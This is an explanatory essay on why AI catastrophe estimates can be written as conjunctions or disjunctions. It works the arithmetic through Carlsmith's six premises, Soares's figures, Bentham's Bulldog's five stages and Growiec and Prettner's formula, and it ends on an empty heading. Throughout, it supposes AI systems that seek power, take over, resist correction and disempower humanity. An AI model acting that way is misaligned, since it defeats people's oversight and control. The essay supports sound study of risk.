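# Why any AI risk estimate can be written as either a conjunction or a disjunction

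## The dispute and the logic it uses

An AI risk estimate is a probability of catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. There are no past cases to count, so estimators tend to break the outcome into smaller events, judge how likely each one is, and combine the results. They can write the combination in conjunctive form, where the outcome occurs only if every event on a list occurs ("A and B and C"), or in disjunctive form, where it occurs if at least one does ("A or B or C").

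Since at least 2008, people who disagree about AI risk have also disagreed about whether to treat catastrophe as a conjunction or a disjunction. Those who think catastrophe unlikely often say that it requires many things to go wrong. Those who think it likely often say that avoiding it requires many things to go right. By elementary logic, either side can write its estimate in either form without changing the number. The real differences are in which events each side counts, whether its list leaves anything out, and how strongly the events depend on one another.

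### The two claims as people make them

Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives a clear recent version of the sceptical claim in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The article describes how a team of three tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. The AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that pose the threat, the power to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without humans to maintain it. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible.

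In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that sceptics need to be right about only one of their objections for the pessimists to be wrong. Suppose there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that the pessimists are wrong. Vermeer's list joins requirements for extinction with "and", while Hanania's joins reasons for survival with "or", so the sceptics use both forms. One of Hanania's readers replied with the reverse argument, that AI could kill us in many ways and only one of them has to work.

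Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022), argues the pessimistic side in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks survival is a narrow target, because a great deal has to go right in the state of the world, in the technical work of making AI systems safe, and inside the organisations that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to see catastrophe as the narrow target. He puts the probability of catastrophe above 90%.

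Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, later argued for a similar conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is …*, a defense of the book, rests its case on a "conjunctive claim" that humanity must solve a set of diverse and hard problems all at once, under severe time pressure. Soares calls a very similar claim disjunctive because he is describing catastrophe, which any one failure could cause, rather than survival, which requires solving every problem.

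### Events, "and", "or" and probability

A journey on two trains, one to a junction and another from there, can illustrate the logic. An event is something that either happens or does not. A is the event that the first train reaches the junction on time, and B is the event that the connecting train runs. The negation of A, written "not A", is the event that the first train does not reach the junction on time. On any given day, exactly one of A and "not A" occurs.

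The traveller completes the trip only if the first train is on time and the connection runs, so success is a conjunction. The trip fails if the first train is late or the connection does not run, so failure is a disjunction. This follows from one of De Morgan's laws, which states that the negation of an "and" is an "or" of negations. In logic, "or" includes the case where both things happen, so the trip also counts as a failure if the first train is late and the connection does not run.

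Suppose the traveller keeps a record of 100 winter days.

| | Connecting train runs | Connecting train does not run |
|---|---|---|
| First train on time | 72 days | 8 days |
| First train late | 8 days | 12 days |

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. Here it is the share of days on which something happens. The first train is on time on 80 of the 100 days, the connection runs on 80, and the trip succeeds on 72, so the probability of success is 72% and of failure 28%. For an event that can happen only once, such as an AI catastrophe, a probability measures how confident someone is that it will happen, but the same arithmetic applies.

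A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. Of the 80 days with a punctual first train, the connection ran on 72, so the probability of B given A is 90%. Of the 20 days with a late first train, it ran on only 8, so the probability of B given "not A" is 40%. Multiplying the probability of A by the probability of B given A gives the probability that both occur, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This holds for any two events, whether or not they are related, and the chain rule extends it to longer lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster by the probability that humanity avoids every existential endpoint given that disaster, and notes that this does not require assuming independence.

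Two events are independent when learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The two trains are not independent. The second train runs 80% of the time overall but 90% of the time when the first was on time, presumably because snow that delays one train also tends to stop the other. Snow is then a common cause, a factor that affects the probability of several events in the same direction. A traveller who ignored it and multiplied the two overall figures, 0.8 × 0.8, would expect to complete the trip on 64 days out of 100, when the correct figure is 72.

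Hanania's 89% depends on the same shortcut, since it multiplies ten overall probabilities as if the objections were independent. If the objections were either all true or all false, the chance that at least one is true would be 20%.

### What a ceiling and a floor leave open

A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. The trip succeeds only if the first train is on time, so the probability of success (72%) cannot exceed 80%. A disjunction is never less probable than its most probable part. The trip fails whenever the first train is late, so the probability of failure (28%) cannot be below 20%.

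People often wrongly infer from these facts that conjunctions are unlikely and disjunctions likely. The facts put a ceiling on a conjunction's probability and a floor under a disjunction's, but the probability can be far from either. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, an essay on the framing dispute, gives the simple counterexample of an event made of ten conjuncts with a probability of 99% each. If the ten are independent, their conjunction has a probability of about 90%. Even if they are dependent, its probability is between 90% and 99%, because each conjunct fails 1% of the time and the chance that at least one fails is therefore at most 10%. By the same reasoning, a disjunction of ten events at 1% each has a probability of at most 10%.

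If ten conjuncts each have a probability of 50% and are independent, all ten occur together less than once in a thousand times. If they always occur together, the conjunction has a probability of 50%. The probability of a conjunction therefore depends on how probable its parts are and how they are related, and the word "and" alone doesn't determine it.

The essay grants that "conjunctive things are unlikely" is sometimes a good heuristic. It seems to work when the parts have middling probabilities and don't depend heavily on each other. Whether the events on a list of AI risks meet those conditions is a question about AI and institutions, and the essay objects that arguing over whether to call the risk conjunctive or disjunctive distracts people from it.

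### How the labels entered the debate

The vocabulary is older than most current estimates. Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, defended the prospect of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI passes from below human ability to far above it very quickly. Yudkowsky offered three arguments: that computers would come to do the research that improves computers, that small differences in brain design separate humans from much less powerful chimpanzees, and that an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He called these arguments to some extent disjunctive, since a takeoff might follow even if only one of them were true. A reader objected that he kept giving arguments that a takeoff was possible and treating them as proof that it was inevitable. The objection has force, because several routes to an outcome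 only set a minimum for its probability, and that minimum may be low.

Three years later, the worried side made the opposite argument, that a reassuring scenario required too many claims to be true at once. In their published correspondence (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the donor Jaan Tallinn discussed whether the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was doing useful work. Karnofsky expected that an AGI that arrived suddenly would resemble Google Maps, recommending actions and leaving people to carry them out. Tallinn restated this as a conjunction: the first AGI would be of this kind, AND it would have no side effects, AND nobody would use it to build an AGI of another kind. He gave the scenario less than 10% on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than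 1% after weighing other evidence.

Karnofsky did not fully accept the summary. He answered that one can rephrase any prediction to sound like a product of indefinitely many conjunctions. Neither man doubted the mathematics, but they disagreed about which scenario required many questionable things to be true at once. Karnofsky thought it was the one in which the institute's work proved useful, while Tallinn thought it was the Google Maps scenario.

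In November 2011, the post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, getting better at doing so each time. The post disputed a draft in which Luke Muehlhauser argued that such an explosion may have a fair probability because, like the evolution of eyes, it can come about in many ways.

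The post replied with the example of a shopper called Mary. We can predict that Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. We can also predict that she will buy something if she has money, she needs something, and the supermarket is open. The post concluded that a disjunctive framing does not by itself make a prediction more credible.

That much is right, but the post went on to claim that a precise definition of "explosive recursive self-improvement" would uncover a long list of requirements, all of which must hold, and that this would bring the probability down. This claim is weaker. Spelling out requirements may lead people to notice something they had overlooked and lower their estimates, but describing an event's requirements in more detail does not make the event less probable. One commenter replied that without a sketch of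 the actual requirements, the post had only kept open the possibility that the risk was low. The commenter drew up a short list and put its first three items at 98% or higher, which left nearly all the doubt on the fourth, the problem the institute was working on.

In another comment under the post, a reader called the question a false dichotomy. Any Boolean function, meaning any statement whose truth depends only on which of its component events occur, can be written as either a disjunction of conjunctions or a conjunction of disjunctions. Mary's two lists combine into a conjunction with a disjunction inside it: she has money, and the supermarket is open, and she is hungry or thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Multiplying this out gives an equivalent disjunction of three conjunctions: money, an open supermarket and hunger; or money, an open supermarket and thirst; or money, an open supermarket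 and the need for a coffee machine.

The labels remained in use anyway. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* (2022), a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines both types. In a conjunctive risk model, the disaster occurs only if several conditions all hold, so it is at most as likely as any single condition. In a disjunctive risk model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as any single condition. The entry's conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which has six conditions, and its disjunctive example is Soares's 2022 post.

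The EA Forum entry also calls both types simplifications, since a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. This caveat matters more than the pairing of Carlsmith with Soares, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the two men disagree about form. "Conjunctive" and "disjunctive" describe how someone has chosen to write a model down.

Philosophers and reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* continued to argue in 2025 and 2026 over how likely catastrophe is. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on a paper about the ways humanity might survive, examined the limits of "linear" models of risk. The reviews include *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) and *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026).

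### Questions to put to an estimate

Anyone who wants to know what a given number rests on can ask, in this order:

1. What does the estimate look like in the opposite form, and does the number stay the same?
2. If two people offer opposing lists, has one merely rewritten the other's, or do the lists contain different events or different probabilities?
3. Does the list cover every way in which the outcome could come about?
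4. Why does it count these events, and not a finer or coarser division of the same ground?
5. Does it concern a single AI project, or all projects over time?
6. How far do the events depend on one another, and do the probabilities allow for that?
7. Would the same person have given a different number if the question had come in the other form?

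## Rewriting an estimate in the opposite form

Reliability engineers routinely turn lists of failures into lists of successes. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works back through "and" and "or" gates to the smaller faults that would cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, explains that an engineer can turn a fault tree into a success tree, which shows how to prevent the unwanted event and provides equivalent information. According to *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, a chapter of a reliability manual, the engineer does this by replacing every basic event with its inverse and swapping the "and" and "or" gates. The same method works for an AI risk estimate, with one further step for the probabilities.

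### The procedure

1. Name the outcome, and be exact about what counts. "Extinction" and "extinction caused by an AI acting against its makers' wishes" have different negations.
2. Write out the listed events with the "and"s and "or"s that join them, so that the outcome occurs if and only if the whole expression holds.
3. Negate the outcome, and negate every event on the list.
4. Change each "and" to "or" and each "or" to "and". Brackets stay where they were.
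5. Carry the probabilities over. An event with probability p has a negation with probability 1 − p, under the same condition as before.

De Morgan's laws justify steps 3 and 4. For any events A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ:

- "not (A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)" is the same event as "not A₁ or not A₂ or … or not Aₙ";
- "not (A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ)" is the same event as "not A₁ and not A₂ and … and not Aₙ".

The law for "and" holds because a conjunction fails exactly when at least one of its parts does not occur, which is the event on the right-hand side. Applying this law to the events not A₁, …, not Aₙ shows that "not (not A₁ and … and not Aₙ)" is the same event as "A₁ or … or Aₙ", since two negations cancel. Negating both sides gives the law for "or".

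For the probabilities, write P(A) for the probability of A and P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. For a conjunction of n events, the chain rule is:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The proof is short. By definition, P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Put that fraction in place of each conditional probability above, and every denominator cancels with the numerator before it, which leaves only the probability that all n events occur. (The definition requires that P(A) is not zero.)

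A disjunction needs more care, because several of its events may occur together and simple addition would then count the same possibility twice. The remedy is to go down the list and ask which event is the first on it to occur. Either B₁ occurs; or B₁ fails and B₂ occurs; or B₁ and B₂ both fail and B₃ occurs; and so on. No two of these cases can happen together, so their probabilities add up:

P(B₁ or … or Bₙ) = P(B₁) + P(not B₁) × P(B₂ | not B₁) + P(not B₁ and not B₂) × P(B₃ | not B₁ and not B₂) + …

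To show that the two forms always agree, let q₁ be the probability that the first event on the list fails, q₂ the probability that the first two both fail, and so on up to qₙ, the probability that all of them fail. The terms of the sum are then 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂, and so on up to qₙ₋₁ − qₙ. When we add them, everything cancels except 1 − qₙ. The sum therefore equals one minus the probability that all the events fail, which is the same probability that the chain of failures gives for at least one event occurring.

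The conversion works even when the events are not independent, as with the two trains in the earlier example. The trip fails if the first train is late (20%) or if it is on time and the connection does not run (80% × 10% = 8%). The total chance of failure is 28%, which adds up to 100% with the 72% chance of success from the chain rule.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger on philosophy and effective altruism, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and rejected its near-certainty that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. He listed five things that might prevent this and gave each a probability. Max Harms, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. His reply includes a paraphrase of the five stages that spells out what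 each probability is conditional on, and the blogger agreed that it was accurate. In brief:

- There is a 10% chance that people never build AIs that could plausibly decide to seize power.
- If they do build them, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training leaves the AIs well enough aligned to pose no existential threat.
- If ordinary training does not achieve this, there is a 70% chance that researchers invent other methods that do, and that developers use them.
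- If no method is sufficient, there is a 60% chance that people catch the AIs behaving dangerously, shut them down, and ban them until someone solves alignment.
- If that fails too, there is a 20% chance that advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity.

For Bentham's Bulldog, the outcome in step 1 is that a misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from them. He separately estimates a chance of about 8% that people use AI to bring about an equally bad result in other ways. The negation of his outcome therefore includes some very bad futures, so its probability is not the chance that AI turns out well.

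He wrote the list in disjunctive form, since any one of the five is enough for survival in this narrow sense. Steps 3 and 4 turn it into a conjunction. Catastrophe occurs if and only if people build the AIs, and ordinary training does not align them, and nor do other methods, and people do not stop the AIs in time, and the AIs are able to defeat humanity. Step 5 turns 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20% into 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. The chain rule then gives

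0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02592,

or 2.6%, which is the figure he reports. The table works out both forms together.

| Way to survive | Probability if all those above fail | Probability that it is the first on the list to succeed | Probability that every one so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds such AIs | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 63% | 27% |
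| Other methods align them | 70% | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| People stop them in time | 60% | 4.86% | 3.24% |
| They cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 0.65% | 2.59% |

The third column adds up to 97.4%, the probability of survival, and the last entry of the fourth column is 2.6%, the probability of catastrophe. Each entry in the third column is the drop from one row of the fourth column to the next (from 27% to 8.1%, for instance, is 18.9 points), so the intermediate values cancel in the sum, as in the proof above.

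Bentham's Bulldog uses both forms. He introduces the five items as ways in which we might not all die, and later treats the many controversial steps in the case for catastrophe as a reason for scepticism. This is the same argument written as a conjunction, so a reader who counted it twice would end up too optimistic.

In the third column, "first" refers to the order of the list, so a route gets credit only for the cases that the routes above it leave over. The column therefore doesn't rank the routes by how much his optimism depends on them, even though ordinary training is far ahead at 63%. A fairer test is to remove one route and keep the other conditional probabilities the same. Removing either ordinary training or the other alignment methods raises the probability of catastrophe from 2.6% to 8.6%, so the two routes matter equally to his estimate, although the table credits ordinary training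 with more than three times as much.

His figures are less settled than the arithmetic. He lists a 60% chance that people stop the AIs in time, but his discussion of that stage puts it at around 50%, which would raise the estimate to 3.2%. He also raised the chance that a superintelligence could kill everyone from 70% to 80%, which moved the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. This revision changes both forms of the estimate, lowering the probability of the last survival route by about a third of a percentage point and raising the probability of catastrophe by the same amount.

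One reader objected to a related passage, which notes that if five stages each have a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%. The reader expected errors in the five predictions to be correlated and asked why Bentham's Bulldog had combined them as if they were independent. But the multiplication doesn't assume independence, because he states that each probability is conditional on the others not working out. If failure at one stage makes failure at the next more likely, the later probability should already be higher to reflect that. It is fair to ask whether he adjusted his figures enough, but rewriting the estimate in the opposite form can't settle that.

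### A formula that mixes "and" with "or"

Many estimates are neither a plain chain nor a plain list of alternatives. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a compact example. The two economists ask how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and they begin with a decision tree of four events:

- T: transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a chosen period (probability p₁).
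- K: the AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere (p₂, given T).
- M: its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start (p₃, given T and K).
- N: it is non-corrigible, meaning that it will not correct its goals when circumstances or new information show them to be harmful (p₄, given T and K and not M).

Two paths lead to catastrophe, which they define as extinction or permanent disempowerment. On one, a misaligned AI takes over. On the other, the AI that takes over is well aligned at first, but its goals later turn out to be harmful and it resists correction. The probabilities of the two paths add up to

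p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Both terms contain p₁p₂, so the formula factors into p₁p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]. The bracket is the probability, given a takeover, that at least one of M and N occurs. It is the "which comes first" sum for two events, so it equals 1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). With all four probabilities at 50%, the bracket is 75% and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 18.75%, or about 19%.

In words, catastrophe is "T and K and (M or N)". To negate it, negate the four events and exchange the connectives. Survival is "not T, or not K, or (not M and not N)": transformative AI does not arrive, or it does not take over, or it is both aligned and corrigible. Taking these in order gives

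(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

and Growiec and Prettner arrive at the same sum for the benign outcomes by following the other branches of their tree. With every probability at 50%, it is 50% + 25% + 6.25% = 81.25%, which is what 18.75% leaves over.

The example also shows what logicians mean by normal forms. An expression is in conjunctive normal form if it is an "and" of "or"s, and in disjunctive normal form if it is an "or" of "and"s, where the smallest parts are single events or their negations. A single event counts as an "and" or an "or" with one member. Catastrophe and survival each have both forms:

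| | Conjunctive normal form | Disjunctive normal form |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | T and K and (M or N) | (T and K and M) or (T and K and N) |
| Survival | (not T or not K or not M) and (not T or not K or not N) | not T or not K or (not M and not N) |

De Morgan's laws connect diagonally opposite cells. Moving along a row means multiplying out, as when Mary's supermarket list became three separate shopping trips, and it leaves the outcome unchanged. A writer who wants catastrophe to look disjunctive can therefore use the disjunctive version in the top row, without changing the subject to survival.

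The factor (1 − p₃) in the formula prevents double counting. The two bracketed conjunctions in the top right cell overlap, because an AI could be both misaligned and non-corrigible. If p₄ applied to every AI that takes over, aligned or not, adding p₁p₂p₃ and p₁p₂p₄ would count that overlap twice and give 25% instead of 18.75% when every probability is 50%. Multiplying by (1 − p₃) restricts the second path to AIs that start out aligned.

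Negating the formula also gives information that its total leaves out. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known people's overall figures. They ask readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their scenarios give a probability of catastrophe between 15% and 20%. The last three columns below show the results of applying the survival formula to these scenarios.

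| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Catastrophe | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

Someone who holds the first set of values expects to survive mainly because the technology will not arrive in time. Under the second set, survival depends mostly on people keeping control, and under the third, mostly on their losing control to an AI that treats them well. People holding these different sets would agree on the overall probability but on almost nothing else. Growiec and Prettner similarly point out that scenarios with the same probability of catastrophe can differ greatly in economic growth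 and welfare.

In another of their scenarios, named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, p₃ is 1 and p₄ is left blank. The blank is correct because p₄ is conditional on an aligned takeover, and there are none if every AI that takes over is misaligned. The formula then reduces to p₁p₂.

### Errors that betray a bad conversion

A useful check is to calculate separately the probability that the outcome happens, using one form, and the probability that it does not, using the other. If the two do not add up to 100%, at least one calculation contains an error.

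Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes is the easiest mistake to catch. Bentham's Bulldog's five percentages add up to 230%, which can't be a probability of survival. The error is harder to notice with smaller numbers. Five independent ways to survive at 10% each seem to make 50%, but the true figure is 41% because two or more sometimes occur together. For the trains, adding the two overall failure rates gives 40% instead of 28%, since the 12 days on which both trains failed count twice. Overlap can also be hard to spot from the wording. As Harms points out, Bentham's Bulldog counts a global ban among the reasons why people might never build dangerous AIs, and a worldwide ban appears again in the stage where people shut such AIs down. The arithmetic works only because the later stage is limited to futures in which the AIs already exist.

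Multiplying unconditional probabilities is a harder mistake to detect, because the estimates of success and failure can still add up to 100%. The traveller who ignored the snow and expected 64% of trips to succeed would also expect 36% to fail, and both figures are wrong. The 100% check can catch errors in the conversion, but not errors in the probabilities being converted.

Each conditional probability also depends on the order of the stages. Bentham's Bulldog's 20% for "they cannot defeat humanity" applies to AIs that no method has aligned and that people have failed to stop. If that stage came first, its probability would apply to AIs in general and might be quite different. The total would stay the same only if we re-estimated the conditional probabilities for the new order.

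A longer list shows how a probability can be assigned the wrong condition. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) uses the "Doom Train" of the debate host Liron Shapira, a list of 11 claims such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't be a physical threat". On this account, anyone who rejects the pessimistic view must accept at least one of the claims. Robins merges two of them and puts no number on another, which leaves nine probabilities. He arrives at 42.2% before adjusting for the views of forecasters. Because the list looks like a disjunction of ways to survive, a reader might instead subtract each probability from 1 and multiply the results, which gives less than 7%.

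Much of the gap comes from his 80% estimate that people will enjoy peace once they solve "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent AI. This can save people only if they do solve it, and he gives that only 20%. The two claims should be joined by "and", inside a larger "or". More generally, "if we survive, at least one of these claims is true" is only a one-way implication. De Morgan's laws turn it into "if all of these claims are false, catastrophe follows", which allows a catastrophe even when one of the claims is true. For an equivalence, each claim must also be enough for survival by itself, which is why step 2 requires "if and only if".

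Another common mistake is to negate the outcome in the four-event formula and swap the "ands" and "ors", but forget to negate the events. Survival then becomes "T or K or (M and N)", so the arrival of transformative AI would be enough to guarantee it. With all four probabilities at 50%, this "survival" has a probability of 50%. Adding the 18.75% for catastrophe gives 68.75%, when the total should be 100%.

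When people negate a sentence, they often negate its parts but forget to change the connective. Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*, asked 21 people without special training to deny everyday sentences such as "Mary likes espresso and she enjoys biscotti." The correct denial is that she doesn't like espresso or doesn't enjoy biscotti. No response took that form, and 66% denied both halves. When the sentence had "or" in place of "and", 67% of the denials were correct. The scoring counted "Mary doesn't like espresso" as an error, but accepting such answers would have raised the success rate for "and" only to 14%. In a companion experiment, 22 other people read that Bob had denied wearing, say, a yellow shirt and blue pants, and picked the combinations of clothes he might have worn. Only 18% chose the correct three, while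 45% chose just the combination with neither item.

Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people think of one possibility at a time and tend to stop after the first, which is that neither thing is true. That is the full answer when negating an "or" statement, but only one of three possibilities when negating an "and" statement. The samples were small and the sentences had nothing to do with risk, so the percentages may not carry over to people who estimate probabilities for a living. The error still matters for this debate because it affects conjunctions far more than disjunctions, and sceptics often present catastrophe as a conjunction. In the train example, someone making this mistake would replace "at least one train fails", which happens on 28 days, with "both trains fail", which happens on 12. With Bentham's Bulldog's list, they would replace "catastrophe needs all five failures" with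 "survival needs all five successes", which would require humanity to refrain from building dangerous AIs and also align the ones it had built.

### What a correct conversion proves

Anyone who accepts Bentham's Bulldog's five conditional probabilities must accept both a 2.6% chance of catastrophe and a 97.4% chance that it doesn't happen. It makes no sense to find one of these reasonable and the other absurd. Nor does it make sense to complain that he reached a low number by making catastrophe conjunctive, since the disjunctive version of his list gives the same number. A critic has to say which figure is wrong or which event is missing. Harms does both, arguing that estimates built from many middling stages tend to come out too low and naming routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out.

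The conversion cannot settle such complaints, because it preserves any mistakes in the original list. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and a success tree made from it has the same gaps. The conversion also cannot show that the estimator divided the possibilities into sensible events, since a list that splits one event into five can be converted just as easily. Bentham's Bulldog's stages leave out the case where an aligned AI carries out the orders of someone who wants to do terrible harm. Rewriting the stages as a chain of failures does not add that case, which is why he needs the separate 8%.

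## Telling a rewritten list from a different list

An opposing list may be the original one rewritten, in which case it can't confirm or contradict anything. It may instead give the same events different probabilities, or count different events. Joseph Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares produced examples of each in 2021. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith collected comments that Soares and other reviewers made on a draft.

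### Carlsmith's premises and their mirror image

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe, loosely, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He worries about APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they can work out what they would gain from power over people).

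His argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that those above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability that it is true | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 60% |
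| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 35% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 60% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six probabilities unchanged, so their product no longer matches that estimate.

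An appendix gives a shorter version: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and deployed unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%. The short version drops the premise about incentives, so it is not quite the long one with some steps merged. Carlsmith lowered the alignment figure from 40% to 35% to account for this, because he thinks unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive when nobody has a strong incentive to build them. The two figures are consistent if the probability is 15% when incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

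Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version cannot be less probable than the long one. Yet Carlsmith's unrounded figures make it about half a percentage point less probable. This hardly matters, since he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. But comparing the two versions does reveal a small inconsistency, because their contents differ slightly.

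The appendix also has "positive" versions of both lists, which give reasons why things will be fine. The first reason in the long one is that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070 (35%), the second is that there won't be strong incentives to build them if they are feasible (20%), and so on down the right-hand column of the table. Together the reasons give a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares worries that multiplying several moderate probabilities gives an answer that is much too low. He points out that the positive version doesn't address this worry, because it turns a conjunctive argument for catastrophe into a disjunctive argument for survival and keeps the same total.

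He is right about the logic, because the 95% follows from the 5% and so can't be evidence for it. The positive version could have exposed a problem only if Carlsmith had estimated its probabilities afresh and found that they didn't match the originals. Instead, he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across all the versions, so they were bound to agree apart from rounding. But he replied that he had written the positive version for readers who think scepticism is a virtue and so give low probabilities to whatever claims they see.

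### The same premises with other probabilities

Soares also assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. For the short version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the long version he chose figures off the cuff, to the nearest five points, and got 69%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% |
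| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% |
| Great damage | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith and Soares both use the conjunctive form with the same six premises, so neither the form nor the choice of list can explain why Soares's total is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. They differ most on alignment and disempowerment. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise from 5% to 27%.

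Soares thinks things will go wrong if alignment, even if not extraordinarily difficult, is too hard to finish between when the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI and when someone deploys one. Carlsmith expects a longer period in which researchers learn from working with systems that already show the real problem.

On disempowerment, Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith replied that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, the backlash could include research bans and threats of war. He noted that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked strong reactions. Soares granted that such an event might be enough, but doubted that an AI would have abilities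 in that narrow range. Rewriting the list would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about technology and institutions.

Soares's two totals also differ. Because he is certain of strong incentives, dropping that premise should not change his total. Yet he put the alignment premise at 90% in the long version and 95% in the short one, and gave the same two figures for the remaining premises combined. He had expected the longer list to give a lower number, and took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for how the premises depend on each other. He believes the true probability is higher than either total, partly because some catastrophes would not satisfy every premise.

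Soares and Carlsmith may have been judging different events even where their wording was identical. Soares kept his own category of worrying AI instead of adopting Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. He described it as systems capable of long and deep enough chains of thought to reach very dangerous technologies. He expected the substitution to do little harm, but acknowledged that it might explain some of the apparent disagreement. If he had a more dangerous class of systems in mind, a higher probability of disempowerment follows partly from the definition. Anyone comparing two sets of numbers should therefore check the definitions as well as the wording of the list.

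### A list that counts different events

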